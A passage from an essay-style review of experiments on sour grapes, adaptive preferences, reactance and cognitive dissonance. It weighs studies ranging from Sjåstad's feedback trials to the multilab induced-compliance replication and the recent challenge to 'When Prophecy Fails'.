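Pedersen (2020), in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, summarises six experiments in which Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent gave 1,304 people good or bad news about their performance. In five experiments the news was about a practice trial of a cognitive test, and in the other it was about their academic work. The researchers assigned the news at random, so the people who got bad news were no less able or interested than the rest.

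Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?* describes the procedure. Half of the participants heard that their practice score was in the bottom 20 per cent, and the other half that it was in the top 20 per cent. All of them then imagined scoring in the top 10 per cent on the real test and rated how good they would feel, from 0 to 10. The team had two rival hypotheses about the people who heard they had done badly: they would look forward to success more than the others, because the grass is always greener on the other side, or they would look forward to it less, like the fox.

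Like the fox, people with bad news predicted less happiness from a top score, and in the last and largest experiment they also predicted less pride and gratitude. When the researchers then told participants that they had achieved a top score, the two groups were equally happy, and those who had started with bad news were much happier than they had expected to be. The effect appeared in Norway and the United States, in the laboratory, in the field and online, and in two preregistered replications. Psychologists more often find the opposite mistake, called impact bias, in which people overestimate how strongly a future event will affect them.

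Sjåstad and his team think that people were protecting their opinion of themselves. After bad news, participants said that their performance on such a test had little to do with who they were or how well they would do in life. After the top score, they no longer said so. In a statistical analysis, this denial accounted for part of the link between bad news and low forecasts. The analysis can't establish whether the denial came before the low forecasts, because the team did not assign people to deny the test's relevance. Scientific American takes the change of mind after the top score as a sign that people had known all along that the test mattered, but they may instead have exaggerated its importance because they had just done very well.

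People high in achievement motivation were the main exception. They predicted that a big improvement would bring them joy, and they were right.

### What a forecast of happiness measures

The fable can be read as describing a changed want or a false belief, and the practice-test experiments mostly support the second reading. Participants predicted how happy they would be with a top score, and later ratings showed that those who had received bad news predicted wrongly. They may have cared about a top score as much as before and only misjudged how it would feel.

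Someone who values a goal by imagining how she would feel on reaching it can still decide badly if her forecast is wrong. If the woman with the venture forecasts too little joy and so values success at 75 instead of 100, she will turn down a venture she should take, whatever the source of the mistake. But a mistaken forecast is easier to correct than a changed want, because evidence can show that the forecast is wrong.

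Equal happiness at the end doesn't prove that people still cared as much about the test. A top score is more surprising after a bottom-fifth practice result than after a good one, and the pleasure of the surprise may have made up for caring less. A scale that stops at 10 can also miss differences between people who are all delighted. Even if people did come to care less, their forecasts were too low, because they already knew their poor practice result when they made them.

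Hou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of current failures on predicted well-being for future success*, ran a similar test in China and found that the effect depends on what people think is being tested. Participants estimated quantities such as the weight of a whale or the number of leaves in a picture, tasks hard enough to make any feedback believable. In the main experiment, 407 people heard either that this was a fun test or that it measured intelligence and predicted success in life. They then received a false score and rated how happy they expected to be, out of 10, if they scored in the top tenth next time.

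| Description of the test | Forecast after a top score | Forecast after a very low score |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of intelligence | 9.50 | 8.42 |
| Fun test | 8.45 | 8.65 |

On the supposed intelligence test, a low score reduced the forecast by about 0.6 standard deviations. On the fun test, the difference was only 0.2 and in the other direction. Hou's team counts this as evidence that an unimportant failure makes people more eager, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Their first experiment supports the idea better. In it, 168 people got a good score on one fun quiz and a bad score on another, and they tended to expect more happiness from doing well on the one they had failed.

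The table also shows that people with low scores made similar forecasts whichever description they had heard. The gap on the intelligence test came from the successful people, who forecast more happiness than anyone else. Perhaps everyone would value a top score more on a test of intelligence, and the people who had failed were playing it down. Or perhaps doing well led the successful people to value the prize more. Hou and colleagues never measured how people felt after a real success, so their data can't show which group was mistaken. They also excluded more than a fifth of the people they recruited.

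### Candidates and tuition fees

Bad news about a test makes success seem less likely, but it also hurts people's pride. To find out whether a low chance alone makes people value an outcome less, experimenters have to use outcomes that people do not bring about themselves, such as elections.

Surveys of voters cannot show whether liking a candidate makes people expect him to win or the other way round. To separate the two, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, made candidates seem more or less likely to win and measured how much people liked them. They also looked for sweet lemons, the reverse of sour grapes, in which an unwelcome outcome gains value because it seems unavoidable.

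In the week before the election of November 2000, they questioned 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each questionnaire began with a forecast from an expert group that had supposedly predicted the last four elections to within 1 per cent. There were five versions:

- Al Gore to win by 51 per cent to 43
- Gore to win by 49 to 45
- a tie at 47 each
- George W. Bush to win by 49 to 45
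- Bush to win by 51 to 43

People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be for them, from 1 to 9.

Republicans rated Bush as less desirable the less likely he seemed to win, and Democrats did the same with Gore, which is sour grapes about one's own candidate. Republicans also rated Gore as more desirable as his chances improved, which is sweet lemons. Democrats showed the same trend for Bush, but it fell just short of statistical significance. People with no party showed no trend for either man. Kay and colleagues had predicted this, because someone who doesn't much care about an outcome has no reason to reconcile themselves to it. The lack of a trend also counts against a simple bandwagon effect, which should be strongest among uncommitted voters. Party loyalists still strongly preferred their own candidate on average, so the odds shifted their ratings without reversing their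 preference.

The forecasts told people how popular each man was as well as how likely he was to win, and learning that many others support a candidate can be a reason to think better of him. The team's second study avoided this problem. In it, 203 Stanford students were told that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition fees over three years. The students rated the change, which was a "very large" or small rise or cut, from 1 to 15.

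They found a large cut less desirable when it was unlikely, and a large rise less undesirable when it was likely. For small changes, the odds made no difference. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Tom Pyszczynski, people who thought they had a good chance in a lottery rated the prize as more attractive than people who thought they had a poor chance, but only if the prize was large. Low stakes may also explain why some earlier studies didn't find the effect, since they asked students about events such as more expensive tickets for sports matches.

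The students may still have learned something from the odds. In *Essays in Access-Based Beliefs* (2019), the economist Vinayak Alladi faults the study for not controlling for this. If the trustees think a large rise is 80 per cent likely, for instance, the university probably needs the money, and a student could reasonably mind a necessary rise less than an unnecessary one. A small change would be weaker evidence about the university's finances, so learning could also explain the difference between large and small changes. It explains the attitudes to Bush and Gore less well, because uncommitted voters had as much to learn from the forecast as anyone else.

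The sweet lemons are also surprising because Elster and the economist George Loewenstein had suggested that people savour good events and dread bad ones more as they become likelier. On that view, a likely tuition rise should look worse than an unlikely one, but Kay and colleagues found no sign of dread in participants' ratings. People clearly do feel dread while waiting for an electric shock, so anxiety about an event may not be reflected in how desirable people rate it.

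### Before and after a change takes effect

Both studies used invented odds. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Kristin Laurin compared people's attitudes just before and just after real changes took effect.

Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes the three studies. In San Francisco, Laurin found that people surveyed on the Tuesday after a ban on the sale of plastic water bottles began were more favourable to it than people surveyed on the Tuesday before. In Ontario, she asked smokers what share of their smoking they did in parks and on restaurant patios, where a new law was about to forbid it. Those who answered again after the law took effect gave a lower share than they had the first time, while those who answered again just before it gave about the same share. In the third study, which she had preregistered, Americans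 gave their views of Donald Trump's presidency twice before his inauguration in 2017 and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes became more positive once he was in office, even among people who had wanted another candidate and people who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration.

The chance of the outcome hardly changed in these cases. Everyone knew in early January, for example, that Trump would become president. Laurin's explanation is that an event feels more inescapable once it is part of the present, and people who said the presidency had come to feel more real also showed a larger shift. The smokers' answers suggest that people can make a loss easier to bear by concluding that they hardly used the freedom in the first place, which is again a convenient belief about a matter of fact.

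A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because news coverage and the conduct of the people involved also change when a law comes into force or a president takes office. Kay and colleagues made this criticism of earlier studies of elections. Laurin's short intervals reduce the problem, and the inauguration itself gave people who disliked it little reason to think better of Trump. The size of the shift also varies with the issue. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, support for abortion rights in the United States rose in the year after the Supreme Court's ruling in Roe v. Wade, but attitudes moved less after the court legalised same-sex marriage.

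### When an obstacle raises the value

Losing access to something can raise its value instead of lowering it. Sellers deliberately make products seem scarce, for example by advertising limited editions, and Alladi cites marketing experiments in which goods that were harder to get became more desirable. In a classic 1966 study, the psychologist Jack Brehm and his colleagues offered people a choice of records as a gift, then told them they could not have a particular one. People came to rate that record as much more desirable. Brehm called this reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that someone has taken away or threatened.

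Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, noticed that the two traditions had studied different kinds of barrier. Participants in the record study could still buy the record, whereas research on sour grapes and similar adjustments had mostly dealt with things that had already happened or certainly would. The researchers therefore predicted that people come to accept a restriction if it is certain and resent it if they might still avoid it.

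In one study, researchers first told 76 students that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some students then read that the government would definitely lower the limits. Others read that it would do so only if a majority of officials voted for the change, which was likely. Compared with students who read nothing about the government's plans, those who thought the change was certain supported lower limits more, and those who thought it was only likely supported them less. These effects came from students who drove often. The news did not change the attitudes of students who rarely drove, who had little to lose.

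The team repeated the test with 258 Americans and a ban on using a phone while driving. Some read that the ban was for the United States and others that it was for India, to check whether a definite ban simply looks like better policy than a contested one. If so, the ban's certainty should have changed attitudes whichever country it was for, but it did so only when the ban applied to the participants themselves. Americans who expected a definite ban at home said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them. Those who thought the ban might still fail said that it mattered more, and this was just as true when the chance of failure was "quite small" as when it was "reasonable".

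This result suggests a jump between almost certain and certain, which is hard to reconcile with the tuition study. Students in that study accepted a large rise more readily when it was 80 per cent likely than when it was 20 per cent likely, though nobody told them it was settled. Both findings can be right if people show reactance only when they have a freedom to defend. Drivers choose how fast to go and whether to pick up the phone, and a ban takes that choice away. Students had never had a say in tuition fees, and no single voter chooses the president. The driving experiments also had small groups, of about 25 and 32 people each, and several differences only just reached or only just missed significance. The idea that certainty determines whether people accept or resist an outcome is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

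Better evidence that finality matters comes from *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002), in which photography students chose which of their own prints to keep. Students who could change their minds later liked their prints less than those whose choice was final. Other students did not foresee this adjustment and expected the chance to change their minds to make no difference to how much they liked the prints.

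### Paying, choosing and squeezing

Nearly all of this evidence consists of ratings, and people lose nothing by giving a false one. A student who has failed a test may claim not to care just to save face. Payments and choices are harder to fake, and results from studies that use them are more mixed.

In *Lusting while loathing* (2010), Ab Litt, Uzma Khan and Baba Shiv found that people who had failed to win a prize would pay more for it than people who had won it. But when the losers did get the prize, they were more likely to trade it away. Failure seems to have made them want the prize more and like it less. In a second experiment, people who had missed an expected reward chose a similar item more often but also judged it more harshly. If wanting and liking can move in opposite directions, whether failure appears to lower a goal's value depends on whether researchers measure how people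 rate the goal or how much they would pay for it. The losers could still get the prize, so their willingness to pay more also fits the idea that people resist a barrier they may yet overcome.

Alladi used choices to look for sour grapes in a setting where people's chances of getting an option gave them no information about its value. Each participant, in San Diego or Bangalore, saw a jar of 20 red and green balls in unknown proportions, chose which colour would win, and then picked one of ten sealed envelopes. In one group, seven envelopes gave a draw from the jar and one gave a fixed sum, and in the other group these numbers were reversed. The remaining two envelopes in each group paid participants according to a series of choices between the first jar and a second jar with known contents. The second jar held more winning balls with each choice, and at some point participants switched to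 it.

This point reveals what she believes about the jar. Let p be her probability of drawing a winning ball from the mystery jar and q the known probability at which she finds the two jars equally good. If both jars pay the same high prize H and low prize L, then

p·u(H) + (1 − p)·u(L) = q·u(H) + (1 − q)·u(L)

Subtracting the right side from the left gives (p − q)(u(H) − u(L)) = 0. Since she prefers H to L, p must equal q, however cautious she is about risk.

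Cutting the chance of a draw from 70 to 10 per cent lowered this probability by 2.6 percentage points on average, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The result was significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. Alladi then excluded people whose choices implied a probability below one half, an implausible belief given that they had picked the winning colour themselves. Among the remaining three quarters of the sample, the drop was 3 points, with p-values between 0.024 and 0.096 depending on the analysis. In a separate field study, people with a lower chance of getting a preparation package for the SAT, an American university entrance exam, thought it would be less effective. Those with the most reason to want the package also invested less in it.

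The jar experiment is the closest of these studies to the fable. The unlucky group acted as if the jar held fewer winning balls, not as if money were less worth having, just as the fox decides that the grapes are unripe. To explain the result, Alladi added fear of disappointment to Brunnermeier and Parker's model of pleasant beliefs. High hopes are enjoyable now but make a bad result feel worse later, and the best belief about the jar balances the two. Under assumptions that fit earlier experiments, the best belief becomes more pessimistic as the chance of a draw falls. Under more extreme assumptions, the jar becomes more attractive when it is harder to get, so the model can't predict the direction of the effect without a measure of how much people mind disappointment.

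The economist Alec Smith (2018) gave people different chances of receiving a good through a lottery, then measured how much they valued it, and found that their chances had no effect. Losing a lottery, unlike failing a test, does not reflect on a person's ability. The same is true of Alladi's envelopes, where the effect was small.

In *Sour grapes and sweet victories* (Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues, 2019), 66 hungry people rated snacks and then had the chance to win each one by squeezing a handgrip hard enough, so failure depended on their own strength. Some targets required more force than the person could produce. People later rated snacks they had tried and failed to win about a tenth of a standard deviation lower than snacks they had won. Whether they had tried for a snack at all made a bigger difference to its rating, which is an example of people devaluing options they reject.

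Someone may fail to win a snack because she never liked it much and did not squeeze very hard. If her first rating was too high by chance, a lower second rating would only correct it. The researchers checked this by comparing a model in which values stay fixed and only the ratings fluctuate with models in which trying and succeeding change either the ratings or the values themselves. The model with changing values fitted best. In that model, failure also makes people less willing to try for the same snack again and less likely to succeed. However, it best described only about half of the participants. The researchers also did not compare the snacks people lost with snacks they had never tried for, so winning may have raised the value more than losing lowered it.

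### Letting go

A separate field of research, on how people cope with blocked goals, covers the last stage of the process, in which devaluing the goal eases the disappointment. Psychologists in this field treat changing one's wants as a useful skill. One of their theories, the dual process model, grew out of work on ageing. An old man who can no longer climb mountains can keep trying, or he can come to care less about mountains and more about his garden.

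Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, pooled 235 studies of how people adjust their goals when they run into difficulty. They distinguish letting a goal go, taking up a new one, and being flexible about goals in general, and found that all three were linked with outcomes such as well-being. In earlier reviews, well-being had a correlation of 0.08 with letting go and 0.19 with taking up new goals (7,241 people), and 0.32 with the general habit of adapting one's preferences to circumstances (28,145 people). The correlation of 0.08 means that differences in letting go account for less than 1 per cent of the differences in well-being.

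The review *You have to let go sometimes* suggests why letting go of a goal is less strongly linked to well-being than taking up a new one. Letting go predicts less unpleasant feeling and a better quality of life, whereas taking up a new goal also predicts more pleasant feeling. Having something else to do also makes it easier to stop. In one experiment, optimistic people gave up on unsolvable anagrams sooner if they had another task available.

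Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality, partly because most studies questioned people only once. Contented people may find it easier to drop a goal, so well-being could be the cause of letting go rather than the result. Most of the studies also measured letting go with a questionnaire about people's usual habits, so they provide little evidence on whether devaluing a particular goal eases the disappointment of missing it. That idea is plausible and popular, but it has less direct support than the finding that people say they value a goal less when it seems out of reach.

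People can also stop pursuing a goal without valuing it less, and the expected-utility rule requires only that they stop pursuing it. With a 0.05 chance of getting a licence, the woman should drop the venture even if she still values success at 100. But according to several theories, people suffer if they stop pursuing a goal while still attached to it, or keep pursuing it after they no longer care. On this view, valuing success less does her some good because it matches her wants to what she is doing.

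While her chance stays at 0.05, the lower opinion does her no harm, since she would take the job either way. But if the licensing office changes its policy and her chance rises to 0.40 after she has lowered her valuation to 75, she will stay in the job even though the venture has become the better choice. Scientific American similarly notes that people who fail early may never try again, and so never discover how good success would have felt.

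## How choosing and effort change what people value

People also put things out of their own reach by choosing something else. When the woman with the venture takes the safe job, she may think less of the venture a month later than she did while deciding, although she has learned nothing new about it. The best-known explanation is the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. On this theory, the discomfort of clashing attitudes, which may make racetrack bettors more confident once they have bought a ticket, can also change what people value.

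A hard choice causes this discomfort because the option a person takes has drawbacks and the one she gives up has attractions. The woman can't easily undo her decision to take the job, but she can come to think better of the job and worse of the venture. Her discomfort should be greatest if the options were nearly equal, since she then has the most reason to doubt her decision. Unlike the fox, which thinks less of the grapes because it can't get them, she thinks less of the venture because she turned it down.

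### Free choices and a forbidden toy

Jack Brehm tested the idea in 1956 with the free-choice experiment. People rate or rank a set of things, such as household appliances or art prints, choose between two that they placed close together, and then rate everything again. On average, the chosen item rises and the rejected one falls. The sum of these two movements is called the spread. If a woman chooses the print she ranked seventh over the one she ranked ninth, and they then move to sixth and tenth place, the spread is 2 ranks. For the next 50 years, researchers repeatedly found spread and took it as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

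In 1963 Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith applied the theory to obedience. They told young children not to play with an attractive toy, threatening some with a mild punishment and others with a severe one. The children obeyed, and afterwards those who had faced the mild threat liked the toy less than those who had faced the severe one. On Festinger's account, a child who fears a severe punishment knows why she left the toy alone. A child who faces only a mild threat has a weak reason, so she finds a better one by deciding that the toy isn't much fun. But a severe threat may also make a toy seem more special, so part of the difference could come from children who began to like it more.

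### Why ratings would spread anyway

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that Brehm's method produces spread even if choosing changes nothing, because ratings are slightly unreliable. Suppose a man would give record A an average of 6 out of 10 and record B an average of 8 if he rated them many times. The first time, he happens to rate both 7, so the experimenter offers him a choice between them, and he takes B. When he rates them again, his ratings match his averages of 6 and 8. The chosen record has risen by 1 point and the rejected one has fallen by 1, for a spread of 2, but he likes both records just as much as he did before.

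Errors like this don't cancel out over many people. A second man may truly prefer A by 2 points but also rate both records 7 at first. Across the two men, neither record's average rating changes. But the second man chooses A, so for him too the chosen record rises and the rejected one falls. Each man's choice separates the record he first rated too low from the one he first rated too high. Even if people chose the record they truly preferred only three times in four, the average spread would be 1 point (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2).

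Chen and Risen prove a general version of this. They assume that people's choices depend at least partly on their preferences, and that rankings measure preferences without bias but not perfectly. Suppose people rank print X d places above print Y, and let G be the number of places X is above Y when they rank the prints again. If nobody's preferences change, G equals d on average. People who choose X tend to like it better, relative to Y, than people who choose Y do, so the average G is above d for those who choose X and below d for those who choose Y. The spread is G − d for those who choose X and d − G for those who choose Y, since their chosen print started lower. Both spreads are therefore positive on average.

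Some apparent effects of choosing may reflect preferences that people already had. Egan, Santos and Bloom let four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys choose between two stickers or sweets that they seemed to like equally, then offered them the rejected item or a third that they seemed to like just as much. Children took the rejected item 37 per cent of the time. When the first item was instead given to them at random, they took the one they hadn't received 53 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that rejecting something makes it less attractive. But if the items are apple, banana and cherry, a child who takes the apple over the banana probably has one of three orders of preference: apple, banana, cherry; apple, cherry, banana; or cherry, apple, banana. The banana beats the cherry in only one of them. A child whose preferences never changed should therefore take the banana about a third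 of the time, which is close to the 37 per cent observed.

Festinger's theory implies that hard choices should widen the gap between people's ratings of the chosen and rejected items more than easy choices do, and experiments had confirmed this. But Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, found the same pattern when they simulated people with fixed preferences and unreliable ratings. The gap widened clearly after simulated choices between two items with equal ratings, but hardly at all after choices between a good item and a bad one, because an easy choice reveals little that the first ratings had not already shown.

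Control groups didn't solve the problem either. In many experiments, a control group rated everything twice without choosing. To compare the groups, researchers dropped the people who had chosen the item they first rated lower, about a quarter of the choosers. They couldn't drop the matching people from the control group, because nobody knew what those people would have chosen.

### Three ways to remove the artefact

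Chen and Risen solved this by finding out what the control group would have chosen. In two studies, students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth the first time. Half chose after the first ranking and half after the second. Any spread in the second group's rankings happened before the choice, so choosing cannot have caused it.

| Study | People | Spread if they chose between the rankings | Spread if they chose after both rankings |
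|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one of 12 chosen prints as a prize | 80 | 2.20 ranks | 1.75 ranks |
| 2: the chosen print as a certain prize | 100 | 1.94 ranks | 0.94 ranks |

In the first study, the difference between the groups could easily be chance. The results for the 40 students who chose last also fit the proof closely. On average, the 29 who chose their seventh-ranked print had already moved it a further 1.14 ranks ahead of the other print, and the 11 who chose their ninth-ranked print had already shifted the gap by 3.36 ranks in its favour. The average spread was therefore 1.75 ranks, although the average gap between the two prints changed by only 0.1 of a rank across all 40 students. When Chen and Risen analysed the same data in the traditional way, they got a statistically significant effect of choosing.

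The second study was more likely to produce dissonance, because students knew they would get the print they chose. Choosing seemed to add a full rank of spread, though this just missed significance (p = 0.06). About half of the spread that a traditional experiment would have found was an artefact.

Another solution is to have people choose blind, so that the choice can't reveal what they like. Egan, Bloom and Santos did this with children and monkeys in a later study. Researchers can also assign the choices at random and make people believe the choices were their own. Tali Sharot and her team told people they were choosing between holiday destinations subliminally, when a computer had picked at random. Petter Johansson's team used card tricks to swap the face a person had chosen for the one she had rejected. People still came to prefer what they believed they had chosen.

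*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies with 2,191 people, all using designs that avoid the artefact. The average effect of choosing was d = 0.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), where d, like g, is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The extra rank of spread in Chen and Risen's second study corresponds to a d of about 0.38, so a typical effect is a shift of about one place in a list of 15.

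Enisman and colleagues found no evidence that journals had published only the successful studies. An earlier pooled estimate by Izuma and Murayama was lower, at 0.26. Studies in the newer analysis averaged only about 50 people, and small studies can mislead even when many of them agree. But the flaw Chen and Risen identified can't explain the result, because these studies were designed to account for it. The evidence suggests that choosing does change how much people say they like things, but by less than the older experiments implied.

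### Choices that involve no sacrifice

People may come to like what they chose even if the choice caused them no discomfort. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s that people infer their own attitudes from what they do, much as they would infer a stranger's. A shopper who can't remember whether she likes a shampoo may recall buying it before, conclude that she had a good reason and buy it again. She will be wrong if she bought it in a rush or because it was on sale.

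If people reason like this, even a choice that reveals nothing about their tastes could affect later ones. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested this with real money and no deception. One lottery offered a 32 per cent chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. Some participants first compared it with an obviously worse lottery, for instance because its top prize was only £4.50, and so chose the original. Others compared it with an obviously better one, for instance because its top prize was £4.90, and so rejected the original. The experimenters assigned these comparisons at random, which determined who would choose the original lottery and who would reject it.

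Everyone then chose between the original lottery and a new one that was neither obviously better nor worse, such as a 38 per cent chance of £3.70 and otherwise £1.70. Each participant did this with eight lotteries, and one of their 16 choices determined their pay. If choosing something makes it more attractive, people who had chosen the original lotteries should have been more likely to choose them again.

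The preregistered experiment found no difference. On average, people who had chosen the original lotteries picked them again 6.05 times out of 8, those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times, and those who had never seen them picked them 6.06 times. The comparison between choosers and rejecters included 586 people, after Alós-Ferrer and Granic excluded 132 who had taken an obviously worse lottery at least once. This sample was large enough to give a good chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one Enisman and colleagues report.

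The result counts against the idea that any choice, however trivial, makes people like what they chose. It is weaker evidence against Festinger, because nobody has a reason to regret turning down £4.50 for £4.70. Alós-Ferrer and Granic say nobody has yet found a good way to test, in an economic setting, choices that involve a real sacrifice. Lotteries with stated odds also leave little room for a change of opinion, whereas someone can find new merits in a holiday or a painting.

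### Effort, success and failure

Festinger's theory also implies that people should value things more if they have worked hard for them, because it is uncomfortable to have suffered for something worthless. In a 1959 experiment by Aronson and Judson Mills, people who went through a severe initiation to join a group liked the group more than people whose initiation was mild. In other laboratory studies, people preferred abstract shapes they associated with hard work for a reward to shapes they associated with easy work for the same reward.

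Vinckier and colleagues had hungry participants squeeze a handgrip to win snacks, which let them compare the effects of choosing, succeeding and working hard. Two of the groups also rated 30 snacks that never came up in the squeezing task, and these ratings rose by 0.03 standard deviations on average. Ratings rose by 0.10 for snacks that people tried for and fell by 0.07 for those they declined, so accepting a snack seems to raise its value about as much as declining one lowers it. Winning a snack raised its rating compared with failing to win it, but the force people used to win it made no detectable difference.

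Vinckier and colleagues also addressed Chen and Risen's objection. They simulated people whose values never changed, and their method correctly found almost no effect of choosing or succeeding in the simulated data. The effects in real participants were much larger. The team is more cautious about effort because the experimenters set the force required for each snack, so people could learn little about how much they wanted a snack from how hard they squeezed. Effort may matter more when people decide for themselves how hard to work.

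Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that effort does not reliably increase how much people value things. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on dissonance research, cites studies that followed fraternity members over time and found that hazing did not predict greater solidarity, and studies of military conscription in which serving did not produce the attitudes that would justify it. However, these studies did not randomly assign people to harsh or gentle treatment, and conscripts can always tell themselves that they had no choice.

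### Essays in favour of higher fees

If people come to like what they choose because of dissonance, they should also come to agree with things they say against their own opinion. To test this, researchers ask students to write in favour of an unpopular policy, and either remind them that they are free to refuse or tell them to begin. Students who are told to write can blame the instruction, but those who agree to write have no such excuse, so they should feel more discomfort and relieve it by thinking better of the policy. For decades this was the standard way to study dissonance. In a 1983 study, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper asked students to write about banning alcohol on campus. The effect was very large (d = 2.40), but each group had only ten students.

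Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, based a much larger experiment on this one, with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most of the students heard that their university was considering a large increase in tuition fees, that a committee had enough arguments against it, and that they should write only arguments in favour. In one group, the experimenter told students that taking part was "completely up to you", waited for them to agree and had them sign a form. In another, the experimenter just told them to start. A third group was also free to refuse, but wrote about other topics that the university should look into. Most students had given their opinion of the increase at least a week earlier, and all gave it straight after writing.

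| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Change in support for the policy | Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay in favour, free to refuse | 6.50 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Essay in favour, told to write it | 4.44 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Essay on other topics, free to refuse | 6.91 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel much freer to refuse, but it made no difference to their opinions. The effect of freedom on opinions after the essay was d = −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. At most, freedom to refuse would have added less than a tenth of a point on the nine-point scale.

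Students who wrote in favour of the policy became about half a point more favourable to it than those who wrote about other topics, but they remained strongly opposed, averaging about 2.6 out of 9. They also felt more conflicted and uncomfortable while writing, as Festinger would expect. But among students who were free to refuse, those who felt more conflicted ended up less favourable to the policy, and differences in discomfort did not explain the gap between the groups. Students were asked how they had felt while writing, which weakens a possible defence of the theory, that those who changed their minds had already relieved their discomfort by the time they reported it.

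Vaidis and colleagues think it plausible that the students persuaded themselves. Someone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees may find one or two she had never considered, and so mind the increase slightly less. This could be a reasonable response to new arguments rather than a change made for comfort, though she has looked at only one side.

Earlier experiments may also have exaggerated the effect because researchers usually dropped students who refused to write or who argued for their own side, sometimes as many as 20 per cent of a group. Students with the strongest opinions are the most likely to do either and the least likely to change their minds, so dropping them makes the group look easier to sway. Vaidis and colleagues kept these students in their main analysis. They also ran the analysis without them and got the same result.

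### Objections to the replication

Several researchers replied that students in the group without a choice may have felt too free. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones noted that these students rated their freedom at 4.44 on average, close to the middle of the scale and higher than in most earlier studies. If they also felt responsible for their essays, both groups could have experienced dissonance. Pauer and colleagues added that modern consent forms stress the freedom to withdraw. They reanalysed the data and found that, among students who wrote in favour of the policy, those who felt freer changed their opinions more.

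In their response, *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) identified nine earlier studies that reported support for the theory although the group without a choice had felt even freer. They also argue that the link between feeling free and changing one's mind may have other causes. For example, students with strong opinions may feel less free when writing against them and also be less willing to change them. This criticism is fair, because the experimenters controlled only what each student heard, not how free the student felt. The objection about consent forms is harder to dismiss, but the reminder raised the feeling of freedom by about 2 points on a nine-point scale, which should have had some effect if freedom matters as much as the theory claims.

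Sleegers and colleagues also listed about a hundred earlier experiments of this kind. Most had between 10 and 25 people in each group, and none was preregistered. Groups this small often produce large differences by chance, so if researchers mainly publish striking results, the published effect will look larger than it is. Pooled estimates from such studies had put the effect of freedom at d = 0.51 or 0.81. The studies that Enisman and colleagues pooled were also small, which is a reason to expect the true effect of choosing to be somewhat below 0.40.

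Sleegers and colleagues agree that the replication does not refute the whole theory, because it tested only one method. They are more worried that the theory is too flexible to refute. If people don't change their attitude, a supporter can always suggest that they relieved their discomfort another way, such as by deciding the issue was unimportant.

### The flood that never came

The theory's most famous illustration is a field study, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied a small American group from the inside. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, predicted in 1954 that a flood would destroy the world and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, when neither came, the members held their beliefs more strongly and began trying to convert others, because they had given up too much to admit that the prophecy was false.

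The independent scholar Thomas Kelly disputes this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), reporting that Martin recanted, the group dissolved and its efforts to win converts stopped. He used publications from the time, original notes by one of the book's authors and research into the members' later lives, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. He also had access to Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, which became available in early 2025. According to an article on the history site Bunk, Kelly found evidence that the researchers and the observers they hired had manipulated the group. Riecken quickly gained a high position in it, and members called him "Brother Henry".

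If Kelly is right, the book's account of what happened is wrong, and the researchers may have affected the behaviour they described. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* adds that other cults do not tend to survive failed prophecies. However, the case for dissonance never depended only on the flying saucer group, and the free-choice experiments have to be judged on their own evidence. Even if the book were accurate, it would describe one group without a comparison, and some groups will hold on to a failed prophecy whatever the reason.

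### How much of the theory stands

The best-supported part of the dissonance account is that, after a choice, people like the chosen option more and the rejected one less. The effect is modest, and it survives in experiments that avoid the artefact. Vinckier and colleagues cite studies in which it was more reliable when people remembered their choices, and others in which it lasted between a week and three years.

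Festinger's explanation of the effect has weaker support. Writing against one's own opinion makes people uncomfortable, but there was no sign in the replication that this discomfort changes their minds, and freedom to refuse made no difference. The explanation of the forbidden toy experiment depends on a similar idea, that people adjust their attitudes when they have too weak a reason for what they did. Chen and Risen's objection does not apply to experiments like this one, where everyone does the same thing. But after the failure with the essays, the toy experiment needs a large replication before anyone relies on it.

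Some of the change after a choice may not be a mistake. If a man rates two records, A and B, equally and then picks B, he has learned something about his taste and can reasonably rate B higher. Chen and Risen use his choice as evidence of what he prefers, and he can do the same. Rating B higher is a mistake only if he treats a choice as evidence when it isn't, as people did when a computer or a card trick had made the choice for them. Someone who wants to know whether she has talked herself into a decision can ask how she made it. She can learn something about what she values from a choice she made after careful comparison, but very little from one she made in a hurry or because a friend pushed her.

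## When adapting one's wants is irrational

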